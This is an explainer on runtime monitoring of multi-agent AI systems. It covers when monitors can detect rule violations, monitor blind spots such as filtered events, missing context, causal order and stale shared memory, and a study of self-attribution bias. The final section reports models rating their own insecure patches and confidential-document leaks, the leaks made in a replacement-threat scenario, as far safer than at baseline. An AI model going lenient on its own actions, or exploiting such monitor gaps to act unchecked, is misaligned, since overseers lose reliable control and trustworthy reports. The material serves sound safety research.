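# Independence of runtime monitors from the tasks they check in multi-agent systems

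## What is a runtime monitor, and in what ways can it be independent of a task?

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a running system and checks whether it breaks a stated rule. The system may be a car's braking controller, a web server or, in recent years, a group of AI agents that divide a job among themselves. Some monitors only report what they find, while others can stop an action before it takes effect. Monitors are studied in runtime verification, a branch of computer science whose community grew out of a workshop founded in 2001, although engineers had built monitoring devices long before that.

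A classical runtime monitor is a small program that an engineer writes or generates from a formula. With AI agents, the monitor is often a language model. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models to monitor other AI models during training, evaluation and deployment. Such a monitor may run on the same model as the agent it checks, read the same conversation, or rely on the agent's report of what it did. It is independent of the task to the extent that the causes of errors in the task do not also cause errors in the monitor.

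### Traces, properties and verdicts

The three steps of runtime verification are recording a trace, stating a property and returning a verdict. A trace is the ordered record of events that a running system produces. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, uses the example of a traffic light, where each change of colour and each press of the pedestrian button is an event. One run of the light gives a sequence such as green, yellow, red. Someone has to choose which events to record and install instrumentation, the means of extracting those events from the running system. If the trace leaves out presses of the pedestrian button, no monitor can check a rule that depends on them.

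A property is a precisely stated rule that every trace should satisfy. Mathematically, it is the set of traces that obey the rule, and a violation is a trace outside that set. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish a property from its specification, the text or formula that describes it. One property can have many specifications, and a specification in English may leave it unclear which property its author meant. Language-model monitors have the same problem, since their rules are usually English instructions.

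Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The monitor has to decide whether the observed execution w belongs to ⟦φ⟧, the set of executions that satisfy a property φ. While the system is still running, a trace that has not yet violated the property may do so at the next event. Leucker and Schallhart therefore argue for three verdicts. The monitor returns "false" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the property, "true" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Their example is the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program has initialised. A bad event before initialisation makes the verdict permanently false, and initialisation without an earlier bad event makes it permanently true. Until one of these happens, the verdict is inconclusive.

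Before release, a tester runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, but learns little about inputs nobody tried. Proof aims to cover all possible runs. In model checking, an automatic method, a computer examines every run of a model of the system, but somebody must first build the model, and it may differ from the real system. Runtime verification checks one real run and needs no model, so it works even on a black box. It is also computationally easier. For rules in the form of non-deterministic finite automata, checking one trace is NLOGSPACE-complete, whereas checking that all traces comply is PSPACE-complete, a strictly harder class. However, when runtime verification finds no violation, that result holds only for the run it checked. Leucker and Schallhart suggest that one may think of the method as "testing forever" when the monitor is built into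 the finished product.

An online monitor checks a system while it runs, and an offline monitor checks a stored trace afterwards. A monitor can prevent an action only at a decision point, where the system holds the action until the monitor has answered. Elsewhere it can only observe. An offline monitor therefore cannot block the actions it judges, however accurate it is. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI of how large AI developers supervise their own coding agents. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both monitored these agents offline. OpenAI covered about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with the review arriving some 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, the risk score could arrive after the agent's code had already become part of the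 company's software.

### Systems of several agents

An agent is a large language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop, according to an Anthropic definition quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model reads the text it has been given, reasons, and acts, often by calling a tool such as a search engine, a database or a command line. The tool's result is added to the text, and the loop repeats. At each step, the model can only take into account what fits in its context window, which has a fixed size. Willison reports that the lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 research system saved its plan to a separate memory because the system cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent's task context is everything in its context window when it acts: instructions, conversation, reasoning, tool results and its own earlier output.

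A multi-agent system divides the work among several such loops. Its designers have to decide each agent's role and tools, which agents communicate, what they exchange and how control passes between them (*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Many systems have a central agent, called an orchestrator. *InconLens* (2026) describes it as splitting the user's request into parts, assigning them, following progress and deciding whether to continue, change course or stop. Anthropic built its research system this way, with a lead agent that delegates to subagents working in parallel. A system can also work without a central agent. In the design that *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) proposes, agents take jobs from a queue and add their findings to a shared context, where other agents can build on them or correct them.

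The coordination layer handles messages, delegation, shared memory and the order of work between agents. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two protocols for this layer. The Model Context Protocol standardises access to tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol governs delegation and negotiation among agents. The messages are mostly in ordinary language. In older distributed software, a message was either right or wrong. Between language models, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), meaning can drift over several rounds even though no single step contains an obvious error. A monitor that checks each agent separately may therefore miss this drift.

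### An incident-response system

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint, applies a repair and sends a report outside the company. A monitor requires approval before the repair. Another experiment ties approval to a particular incident, so approval for one incident does not authorise a report on another.

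The same work can be divided among three agents. One diagnoses the fault, one repairs it by restarting servers or restoring data, and one reports to customers. An orchestrator passes the work along, and all of them read and write a page of shared notes. A human engineer grants approvals through a separate approval service, which stores each approval with its incident number. The rule is that no repair may run without approval for that incident. For each incident i, a logician would write:

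¬repair(i) W approve(i)

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W, "weak until", means that the left side must hold until the right side occurs, or forever if it never does. A repair that comes before its approval makes the verdict false. If approval comes first, the verdict for that incident becomes true. The verdict for the whole system can never become true, because another incident may always open, so a monitor can only find that no violation has happened so far.

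Suppose now that the system produces this trace:

1. The approval service records approval for incident 17.
2. The repairing agent restarts the database for incident 17.
3. The diagnosing agent opens incident 18, on the same database, and writes "restart approved" in the shared notes.
4. The repairing agent requests a restart for incident 18.

The request in line 4 breaks the rule if it goes through. The diagnosing agent carried an approval over from one incident to the next, and the repairing agent relied on the notes. Nobody attacked the system, and no agent set out to deceive. Ferrando makes the general point that a model saying an action is approved is not evidence of approval. The paper also distinguishes attempts from effects. If a monitor blocks the request, the restart does not happen, but the attempt stays on record.

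A monitor's miss rate is the share of violations that it does not report. Its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted actions, such as a properly approved restart, that it wrongly reports. Both misses and false alarms are harmful during an outage.

### What a monitor can share with the task

The most obvious thing a monitor can share with a task is the conversation. A shared-context monitor judges an action from within the conversation or working state that produced it, while an isolated monitor runs separately and receives only a chosen part of the task's record. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, calls a reviewer context-independent if it has no access to the conversation that produced the work. In Song's notation, such a reviewer's findings follow P(findings | artifact) instead of P(findings | artifact, G), where the artifact is the work under review and G is the transcript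 of how it was produced.

The monitor may also be the same model as the agent. Model independence means using a different model, typically from another developer. Song warns that this does not guarantee different training data or unrelated errors. For example, two models from different companies might both read "restart approved" and believe it without checking.

A monitor can also be independent in the process it runs in and the privileges it holds, which discussions of AI reviewers can easily overlook. A monitor can run inside the same program as the agent and share its memory and passwords. Bartocci and colleagues count monitors among the parts of a system that everybody has to trust, and they list tamper resistance as one advantage of separate monitor code. Monitor code woven into the program tends to add less running time and has fuller access to the program. Ferrando built software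 that passes each monitor a limited view of events, but acknowledges that this gives no protection against malicious code in the same process. If the repairing agent has administrator rights on the machine where the monitor runs, a mistaken repair could switch the monitor off.

A monitor's independence also depends on its evidence. It can judge from the agent's own account, from events that another component recorded, or from both. In the incident-response system, the agent's account is the sentence "I am carrying out the approved restart", and the separate record is the approval service's log. Help Net Security reports that the Oxford and SaferAI researchers found the same reliance on the agent's account in code review, where the agent submits its work with its own explanation. They also describe a slower process in which agents' tests and documentation accumulate and reviewers later use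 them as the standard for what looks normal, so an agent's blind spots can become part of the checks meant to find them.

Finally, the monitor and the agent can have the same owner, who decides what the monitor looks for and what happens after an alarm. In October 2026 OpenAI described a layered system for monitoring its own models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an AI reviewer reads an agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent looks further into whatever the reviewer flags. An outside owner would have less at stake in the verdict but would probably have less data to examine. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) imagine a bank that logs every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents. They point out that even if the bank paid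 for all that storage, the data would be held by several parties who do not share it.

### Five monitors for one rule

A design can have some of these forms of sharing without the others, so "independent" can mean quite different things. The table lists five ways to monitor the approval rule. The fourth uses a supervising agent, whose job is to watch other agents and intervene.

| Monitor | Conversation | Model | Process and privileges | Evidence | Owner |
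|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repairing agent reviews itself | Same | Same | Same | Its own account and the tool results it has seen | Same |
| A fresh session of the same model reads the request and the agent's summary | Not shared | Same | Separate session, perhaps the same credentials | The agent's own account | Same |
| A different model reads the full transcript | Reads all of it | Different | Separate | The agent's claims together with tool results | Same |
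| A supervising agent reads messages and shared notes | Shares part of it | Often the same | Same coordination layer, plus power to stop other agents | What the agents write to one another | Same |
| A rule checker sits at the tool boundary | Not shared | No language model | Separate, with its own credentials | Approval log and tool requests | Usually the same |

When the repairing agent requests the restart for incident 18, it has already read "restart approved" and acted on it, so to catch the mistake it would have to question its own reason for acting. The fresh session has not read the notes, but if the summary it receives presents the restart as approved, it has nothing to check the summary against. The different model can notice that the only approval carries the number 17, provided that the approval appears in the transcript and the model attends to it. The supervising agent gets the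 error from the same notes that the repairing agent read. The rule checker searches the approval log for incident 18, finds nothing and holds the request.

This trace favours the rule checker, but a different trace might not. Suppose that the repairing agent deletes a directory of damaged files with a command that the system's designers had classed as diagnostic. The rule checker would allow the command because diagnostic commands are permitted. A monitor that had read the conversation could tell that the agent meant the deletion as a repair. The rule checker also cannot check the use of tools outside its boundary. Ferrando limits the paper's guarantees to operations that pass through an installed control point. More generally, a monitor cannot tell a violation from a permitted run if the two are identical in the part of the record it receives.

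### What context adds and what it brings along

There is good evidence that context helps a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* compares monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, with monitors that see only its actions. Those that read the reasoning did better in practical settings. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the same line of research, describes the advantage as potentially large. These results support giving a monitor more to read, but they don't establish that it should work inside the agent's own conversation.

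However, a monitor that reads the agent's text may also adopt the agent's view of things. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers expect even a sharp human reviewer to drift towards the agent's stated intent, according to Help Net Security. They base this on a hazard analysis of a generic developer, which they pieced together from public documents, so they don't measure how large the problem is. A language model that reviews its own work may also show self-attribution bias, a tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

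Context can also mislead an unbiased monitor. It could read the false "restart approved" in the shared notes and reasonably conclude that the restart was in order. Using a different model would not fix this, because the evidence itself is wrong. Withholding the notes would remove the false approval, but also the diagnosing agent's explanation of what was wrong with the database, without which a monitor may be unable to tell a repair from a diagnostic command.

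## What must a monitor see to detect a violation among several agents?

A monitor's verdict can depend only on the events that reach it. Running the monitor separately keeps the agent's reasoning away from it, but neither separation nor a more capable model can supply a missing event. Ferrando states this limit as a precise condition on what the monitor observes.

### When two traces look the same

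Let H be the set of traces that a given system could have produced up to some moment. For a trace τ, let b(τ) be the correct answer to the question the monitor has to settle, such as "violated" or "not violated". Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives after filters have dropped some events and removed details from others. The observation is property-sufficient if, for all traces τ and τ′ in H:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⟹ b(τ) = b(τ′)

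Ferrando proves that a monitor working only from obs(τ), its observation of a trace τ, can always be right about a property if and only if the property has the same answer on any two traces that produce the same observation.

To prove this, first suppose that some monitor is right on every trace in H. It computes its answer from the observation alone, so it gives the same answer on any two traces that look the same. Both answers are correct, so the property must have the same answer on both traces. For the other direction, suppose that the condition holds. For each possible observation, pick any trace in H that produces it, and let the monitor return the correct answer for that trace. All traces in H that produce this observation have the same correct answer, so the monitor is right on every trace in H.

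This shows that the observation is enough to determine a correct answer, but it gives no method for computing that answer. A language model may receive a sufficient observation and still misread it.

In one trace of the incident-response system, the approval service approves incident 17 and the repairing agent restarts the database for incident 17. In a second trace, the approval is for incident 17 but the restart is for incident 18, which is a violation. If a filter removes the incident numbers, both traces become "approval, restart". A monitor that allows this sequence misses the violation, and a monitor that blocks it raises a false alarm on the permitted restart.

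Whether the monitor needs the numbers depends on H. If a system only ever handles one incident, or if each incident has its own monitor, the confusion cannot arise. What a monitor observes can therefore become insufficient even if the monitor stays the same, for example when a company starts to handle two incidents at once.

Ferrando tested the effect with scripted sequences of actions, in which an agent needed approval for an incident before it could send a report on it. Six of the eight requests to send a report broke a rule. With the full set of events, separated by incident, the monitors blocked those six and allowed the other two. When Ferrando removed the separation by incident, the monitors allowed one forbidden report that relied on another incident's approval. They still blocked the other five, because some had no genuine approval for any incident and the rest broke a separate rule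 about a report's destination or content. When the monitors received only events from the tool protocol, they blocked all eight requests, including the two permitted ones, because another part of the workflow recorded the approvals. Ferrando constructed these sequences to expose the failures, so the counts don't measure how often they occur in practice.

Filtering can also make a monitor miscount time. In another of Ferrando's experiments, a repair needed an approval no more than six steps old, and the monitor counted steps by the events it received. If an approval is seven steps old but a filter has dropped three diagnostic readings that came after it, the monitor counts only four steps and wrongly accepts the approval. Someone who removes events that seem irrelevant to save money may therefore change the rule by accident.

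Ferrando's condition is about having the right answer at a given moment, which matters at a decision point. A monitor that only reports can sometimes find out later. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes this with a formula from the theory of fault diagnosis:

G(φ → F K P φ)

The formula G(φ → F K P φ) means that at all times (G), if a fault φ occurs, the observer eventually (F) knows (K) that it occurred in the past (P). The observer knows something if it is true in every run that matches what the observer has seen. Bollig gives examples in which the fault itself is invisible. If a visible symptom always follows two steps later, the observer detects the fault with a fixed delay. If the symptom is certain to appear but may take arbitrarily long, the observer detects every fault eventually, with no limit on the delay. If runs with and without the fault look identical forever,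 no observer can detect it. A wrong restart that later produces database errors might fit the first or second case. An offline monitor could then report it, but the later errors would not help a monitor that had to approve the restart in advance.

### A limit on two agents together

Suppose a company lets each of two agents transfer up to 10,000 a day but limits their combined transfers to 15,000 a day. One day, each agent makes a single transfer of 9,000. Each agent stays within its own limit, but their total of 18,000 exceeds the joint limit.

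A monitor that watches only one agent sees a transfer of 9,000. It would see the same on a day when the other agent transferred nothing, which the company permits. The same is true of a monitor watching the other agent, so neither observation is property-sufficient. Combining their verdicts does not help, because both monitors find no violation, just as they would if each agent had transferred 5,000.

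Giving a monitor access to one agent's conversation would show why that agent made its transfer, but not what the other agent did. Checking the joint limit requires information covering both agents, though the two transfer amounts or a running total would be enough.

If the company limited each agent to 7,500, local monitors could guarantee the joint limit without exchanging any information. But they would block one agent from transferring 9,000 on a day when the other transferred nothing, even though the joint limit permits this. Ferrando notes that, in general, rejecting ambiguous requests can avoid violations while also blocking permitted actions, and that it does not recover the missing information.

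### Rules that no finite trace can settle

Even a monitor that sees everything cannot detect violations of some rules, because at any moment it has only a finite trace of a system that is still running. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) sets out the standard distinction between safety and liveness properties, which Alpern and Schneider made precise. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a finite trace can refute it permanently. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite trace can refute it because any such trace can still be extended into one that satisfies it.

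"No repair without approval" is a safety property, because a single unapproved repair violates it whatever happens later. "Every affected customer eventually receives a report" is a liveness property. A monitor can never declare it violated, because the report may still come however long a customer has waited. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, such as "Every affected customer receives a report within an hour." To detect a violation, the monitor then needs a clock and must know when the hour started.

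Monitorability is the study of which rules a monitor can settle. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, treat it as a matter of degree. At a minimum, a monitor must be sound, meaning that it never gives a wrong verdict. A monitor that never gives any verdict passes this test, so they add stronger requirements:

- An informative monitor reaches a verdict on at least one trace.
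- A persistently informative monitor can still reach a verdict later, whatever has happened so far.
- A violation-complete monitor detects every violation.

Suppose a rule requires that no failure ever occurs and that success is eventually reached. A monitor for this rule is persistently informative, because a failure could occur at any time and would prove a violation. However, the monitor cannot be violation-complete, because a system that runs forever with neither failure nor success breaks the rule without ever producing an event that proves the violation.

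Aceto and colleagues also give the rule that some event happens only finitely often, for which no useful monitor exists. If the event is a database restart, a monitor that accepts after a finite trace would be wrong if the system then kept restarting the database forever, and one that rejects would be wrong if the system never restarted it again. A sound monitor for this rule must therefore give no verdict on any trace. In practice, an operator worried about endless restarts would do better to allow at most five per incident.

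Aceto and colleagues show that if a trace may end at any point, no monitor can both detect every violation of a rule and confirm every trace that obeys it, unless every trace obeys the rule or none does. The monitor must already give a verdict on the empty trace, and since verdicts are final, that verdict must hold for every longer trace.

The word "monitorable" is therefore of little use unless the writer specifies which guarantee it refers to. Aceto and colleagues found that published definitions classify some rules differently, and that some frequently cited definitions contain serious errors. Whether a rule is monitorable can also change while a system runs. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) describes a method by Pnueli and Zaks that detects when the trace so far has made any further verdict impossible, so that the monitor can alert the user. This would be valuable in a monitor for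 AI agents, because an operator could otherwise assume from the monitor's silence that the agents are following the rule.

### Local monitors that exchange partial verdicts

A central monitor that receives every event from every agent could detect a violation of the joint transfer limit. But collecting all events in one place can take a lot of communication, and is sometimes impossible. In *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, Bauer and Falcone (2011) looked for a way to monitor without a central collection point. They had in mind systems such as cars, where many components share a communication bus and monitoring traffic must not slow down the brakes. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for rules about the order of events, such as the approval rule in the incident-response system.

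In Bauer and Falcone's design, each component has a local monitor that sees only that component's events. The monitor starts with the full rule and rewrites it after every event. It replaces whatever the event settles with "true" or "false", and the remainder is an obligation, a formula stating what must still hold. The monitor distinguishes an event that did not happen at its own component from one it cannot see, whereas an ordinary monitor would treat both as events that did not happen. When the rule depends on an event the monitor cannot see, it turns the open question into an obligation about the past and sends the formula to a monitor that can resolve it.

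In the incident-response system, one monitor could observe the repair tool and another the approval service. When the repairing agent requests a restart for incident 18, the monitor at the tool can observe the restart but not the approvals. It would send a query to the monitor at the service, which could check whether incident 18 had been approved and determine whether the restart broke the rule, without either monitor needing the other's full record.

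Bauer and Falcone illustrate the messaging and delay involved using three components, A, B and C, and a rule that events a, b and c must at some point happen together. At step 0, only a and b happen. C's monitor can immediately rule out this step because it detects no c. The other two monitors cannot, so they send queries. At step 1, all three events happen, but no local monitor can detect this alone. After two more rounds of messages, B's monitor reports at step 3 that the rule is satisfied.

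They prove that local monitors never contradict a central one and, with n components, reach the same verdict at most n steps later. Each monitor needs to store only about the last n events. In simulations with three components, they compared this method with a central monitor that received a report from every component at every step. For randomly generated rules, the local monitors sent 24 to 28 per cent as many messages and needed traces 5 to 19 per cent longer to reach a verdict. For rules that followed patterns common in real specifications, the local monitors sent 4 to 22 per cent as many messages and needed traces less than 1 per cent longer.

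These savings are probably smaller in practice. A central monitor would receive fewer messages if components reported only when something relevant happened. Bauer and Falcone also counted messages but did not measure their length, and the formulas inside them can grow. *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau Technique* (2018) describes a later version of their tool that limits this growth, which may make the messages smaller.

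The proof assumes perfect synchrony, which is a more serious obstacle for AI agents. Under this assumption, all components move in shared steps, computation takes no time, and every message arrives by the next step. Bauer and Falcone defend the assumption for cars and aircraft, where engineers design the communication systems to behave this way. Language-model agents may take seconds or minutes per step, and their messages may arrive late or out of order. The bound of n steps then no longer gives a useful time limit, and the monitors may disagree about the order of events.

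### Which event came first

Two agents on different machines have no shared clock exact enough to order all their events, but they do have causal order. One event comes causally before another if the same agent performed it earlier, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Two events with no such chain between them have no causal order, even if a wall clock would put one first.

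Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, shows why this matters with an example from code review. One agent tests a proposed change to a program, another checks it for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it into the main version. The tests pass, and the result reaches the committer. A later test fails, but the message reporting the failure is still in transit when the committer decides. The committer has seen only the pass, so it merges the change.

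A log sorted by the time of sending would show the failure before the merge. A reader might conclude that the committer had ignored a failed test, although the committer could not have known about it. Arrival order is no more reliable, because a message sent earlier can arrive later. Ferrando's model uses delivery order and assumes a central layer that preserves it for each monitor. It does not cover how to reconstruct order across distributed systems. If a repair and its approval reach such a monitor in the wrong order, a permitted repair looks like a violation, or a violation looks like a permitted repair.

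Vector clocks are the usual way to track causal order. Each agent keeps a list that counts the events in its causal past, with a separate count for each agent's events. Every message carries the sender's list. The receiver compares that list with its own, keeps the larger number in each position, and then adds one to the count of its own events for the receipt.

Suppose the test agent's third event is sending the message about the pass, its fourth is the failed test, and its fifth is sending the message about the failure. Once the committer has received the pass, its list has a 3 for the test agent, so the failed test, event 4, is not in its causal past. If the orchestrator had already received the message about the failure when it sent the merge proposal, the proposal would include a 5 for the test agent. The committer would then learn that it was missing later events, even if it had never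 heard from the test agent directly.

Causal Past Logic uses this to write rules about other agents' histories. The expression @A(φ) means that φ holds at the latest event of agent A that is causally visible to the agent making the decision. A rule can also read a value stored at that event, written @A.x. For the code review, Bollig requires, among other conditions:

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate
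@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The operator S means "since". The first line requires the latest visible test result to be for the version the committer is now considering. The second requires that the tests passed at some point and that, as far as the committer can see, nothing since then has failed or restarted the review. Without the first line, a pass for an earlier version could justify merging the current one, which is the same mistake as using the approval for incident 17 to repair incident 18.

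Agents can evaluate such rules without a central monitor because each message carries a vector clock, the truth values of the relevant formulas and any stored values that the rules refer to. Bollig proves that the value an agent computes at an event matches the meaning of the rule at that event, and has checked the core of the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The logic adapts an earlier one for distributed programs. In the new version, the rule's value directly determines which branch an agent workflow takes, so an agent that lacks a clean test result can stop or ask a person.

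The overhead is moderate for small systems. In Bollig's measurements, the code-review rule took less than a tenth of a millisecond per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate series, the added data grew from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes per message as the number of agents rose from 2 to 32. The timings exclude encoding and sending the data. Bollig also had a coding agent write rules from short prose descriptions. In one of three runs on the harder task, it first evaluated the history along the wrong agent's events, a mistake people would presumably make too. It discovered the mistake only when it ran its own tests.

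Even a correct rule in this logic does not prevent the merge in Bollig's example. The committer's decision is right given what it can see, but a test has still failed. A stricter workflow could make the committer request a fresh result and wait for the answer, but this would add a delay, and another test could fail just after the answer was sent. Causal order also covers only the messages that the framework tracks. If agents communicate through a page of shared notes, the page has to carry the same clocks, or one agent can influence another without leaving a trace in the causal record.

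### Agents that act on stale memory

Shared notes cause a further problem, because other agents may change what an agent has read while it is still generating its response. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, models each operation in three phases. The agent reads some entries from shared memory, generates its response, which can take seconds or minutes, and then writes its results.

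Khan calls the basic failure stale generation. Agent A reads an entry, agent B writes a different value to it, and A then commits an action based on the old value. In Khan's constructed example, a flight agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins preparing a booking. The user then changes the date to 21 June through another agent, but the flight agent still books the 14th, even though every component has worked as designed.

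Khan defines three more anomalies for a single shared memory. In a phantom-tool anomaly, somebody removes a tool while an agent is preparing to use it. In a causal cascade, an agent relies on a result that the system has since cancelled. In the third, tool effects occur in a different order than the agent intended, for example when an email announcing a change goes out before the change is made.

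Khan wrote each anomaly as a precise condition on the record of operations and used a model checker to find histories, with at most two agents and four operations, in which it occurs. Khan then wrote programs that detect the anomalies and proved mechanically that they match their specifications. These proofs guarantee that a detector is right about the record it receives, but that record may lack relevant information. For example, to identify a causal cascade, a monitor needs to know which operations the system cancelled and which later operations depended on them, and an ordinary log of reads and writes often doesn't include this. Given such a log, Khan's detector flags every value that no recorded operation wrote. It catches all the cascades that leave a surviving reader, but it also raises a false alarm when an agent reads a value that was there from the start. Recording initial values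 as writes would remove those false alarms.

The pilot comprised 700 scripted traces and 300 sessions with agents running on GPT-4o, a hundred in each of three workloads. Stale generation occurred in every session of one workload, in 35 per cent of another and in 1 per cent of the third. Khan built the workloads to produce high and low rates, and says these figures do not measure how common the problem is. A further 600 sessions followed patterns from the public guides to two agent frameworks. Stale generation occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions in which agents shared a workspace they could all edit, and in none of the other 500. Khan also searched a public collection of 1,242 records of agent failures and found no cases in the 600 that the software could parse. The problem seems confined to systems in which agents can change a shared entry, such as the page of notes in the incident-response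 system, while others are using it.

A stale read does not always affect an agent's decision. Khan took cases from the sessions and replaced the outdated value, which was always an empty entry, with the current one. A reviewing agent changed its decision in all 43 cases, and an engineering agent in 18 of 33. An agent whose writing depended little on what it had read did not change its decision in any of 100 cases. A monitor that reported every stale read would therefore report many harmless ones. To filter these out, it would need information about how the agent used the value.

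Khan's results come from one researcher's preprint, and the most striking rates come from workloads with few agents and simple tasks. In one workload, a runtime that rechecked an agent's reads before accepting its writes reduced stale generation from 33 to 3 per cent of sessions. In the remaining cases, an agent read an outdated entry, wrote nothing to memory and passed its decision on to the next agent. The runtime missed these cases because it checked only operations that wrote something.

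A language-model monitor has the same weakness as the agents, since it also reads, generates and then acts. While the monitor processes a request, an engineer may withdraw the approval it has just read. Likewise, if the requests for the two transfers of 9,000 arrive together, each check may find a total of zero and allow its transfer, even though the monitor can read both agents' records. To prevent this, the system must check the total and release the transfer in one indivisible step, or check again just before the release.

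### What an isolated monitor must still receive

An isolated monitor needs different facts for different rules. The table below lists the facts for each rule in this section and the mistake the monitor will make without them.

| Rule | Facts the monitor must receive | Mistake without them |
|---|---|---|
| No repair without approval for that incident | Approvals from the approval service and repair requests, both with incident numbers | Approval for one incident permits a repair for another |
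| Two agents may transfer at most 15,000 a day together | Both agents' transfers, or a running total, plus the pending request | Each transfer looks permitted |
| An approval must be recent | Timestamps, or every event by which the rule counts time | An old approval looks recent |
| Customers receive a report within an hour | The start of the hour, the current time and all reports sent | A missing report never becomes a violation |
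| Merge only a version that passed its tests | The version number, the latest visible result and its place in the causal order | A pass for another version permits the merge |
| Do not act on outdated shared memory | What each agent read and when, later changes, and cancelled operations | An action based on an old value looks correct |

None of these facts has to come from an agent's conversation. Most come from the components that approve, pay, test or store, which can send them directly to the monitor. A monitor isolated from the conversation can therefore have all the facts it needs to check rules of this kind, while a monitor inside one agent's conversation may have very few of them.

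A monitor can often work from a summary instead of the raw data. Ferrando points out that a monitor needs only a reliable yes or no about an approval, not the password or certificate behind it. However, the monitor then depends on whatever produced that answer. In one of Ferrando's tests, a report contained a secret but was labelled as not containing one. The monitor that received only the label allowed the report, while another that read the text blocked it. When a rule depends on what an action means, such as whether deleting a directory counts as a repair, the monitor needs either a trustworthy label or enough of the task's context to judge.

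## Does a model judge an action more leniently when it took the action itself?

Even a monitor that receives every fact a rule depends on may judge the same action differently depending on where the action appears in the conversation. Suppose an agent has just restarted a database. An operator can ask the agent in the same conversation whether the restart was safe, or paste the command into a fresh session of the same model and ask there. The command and the model are the same, so any systematic difference between the answers comes from the conversation.

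In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured models' tendency to judge an action more leniently when they took it themselves, and found that this bias is common. Developers still have practical reasons to ask a model to judge its action in the same conversation. A follow-up question is easy to add, and the system can reuse its stored computations for text the model has already processed.

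### One action in three positions

The experiments compare three ways of asking a model to rate, for example, a patch, which is a proposed change to a program:

- In the same-turn condition, the model writes the patch and rates it within a single response.
- In the previous-turn condition, the patch appears in the conversation as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the baseline condition, the user pastes the patch into a new conversation and asks for a rating there.

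Khullar and colleagues also varied who produced the action. In an on-policy test, the model judges what it has just produced, while in an off-policy test it judges material from another model, a person or a fixed dataset. An experimenter can combine an off-policy action with the previous-turn condition by inserting a patch from another source where the model's own reply would be.

Their main tests used four datasets:

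- For code correctness, models wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a patch works. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common.
- For code risk, they added comments to the program files that posed as notes from the maintainers and asked for something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only patches in which the model had followed the comment, so every patch was insecure.
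- In an email simulation, an AI assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders.
- In 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scams, the model rated actions that it had not chosen. This dataset is off-policy throughout.

The study found the bias in all ten models it tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though not in every combination of model and task. The newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, and others, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024.

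### What happened to the ratings

Khullar and colleagues used a measure called AUROC to find out how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. If r⁺ is the rating of a randomly chosen passing patch and r⁻ the rating of a randomly chosen failing one, then:

AUROC = P(r⁺ > r⁻) + ½ P(r⁺ = r⁻)

A monitor that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The monitor's AUROC fell from 0.99 at baseline to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. Ignoring ties, it put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order at baseline, 8 in the previous-turn condition and 11 in the same-turn condition.

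These figures seem to cover a single model, GPT-5, rating its own patches. One passage of the paper names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but according to the description of the plotted data, Claude was the outside judge of GPT-5's work. A baseline of 0.99 is very high for a model that only reads patches and doesn't run them, so the failing patches in this set may have been easy to recognise. The loss could be larger or smaller on harder ones.

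The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing patches. This made the two groups harder to tell apart, and changing the threshold can't fully correct that. If every rating had risen by the same amount, the order would have stayed the same, and a developer could have compensated by raising the threshold.

The study also tested whether the monitor would approve the insecure patches. In one setting, the monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as the monitor's own. The study doesn't tie this figure to a particular model, and it shouldn't be read as an average over all ten models.

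In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk at baseline, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were between five and ten times less common. In the computer-use tests, Khullar and colleagues excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, or substituted a safer one. A self-monitor might have been strictest in those cases, so the remaining ratings may overstate the bias somewhat.

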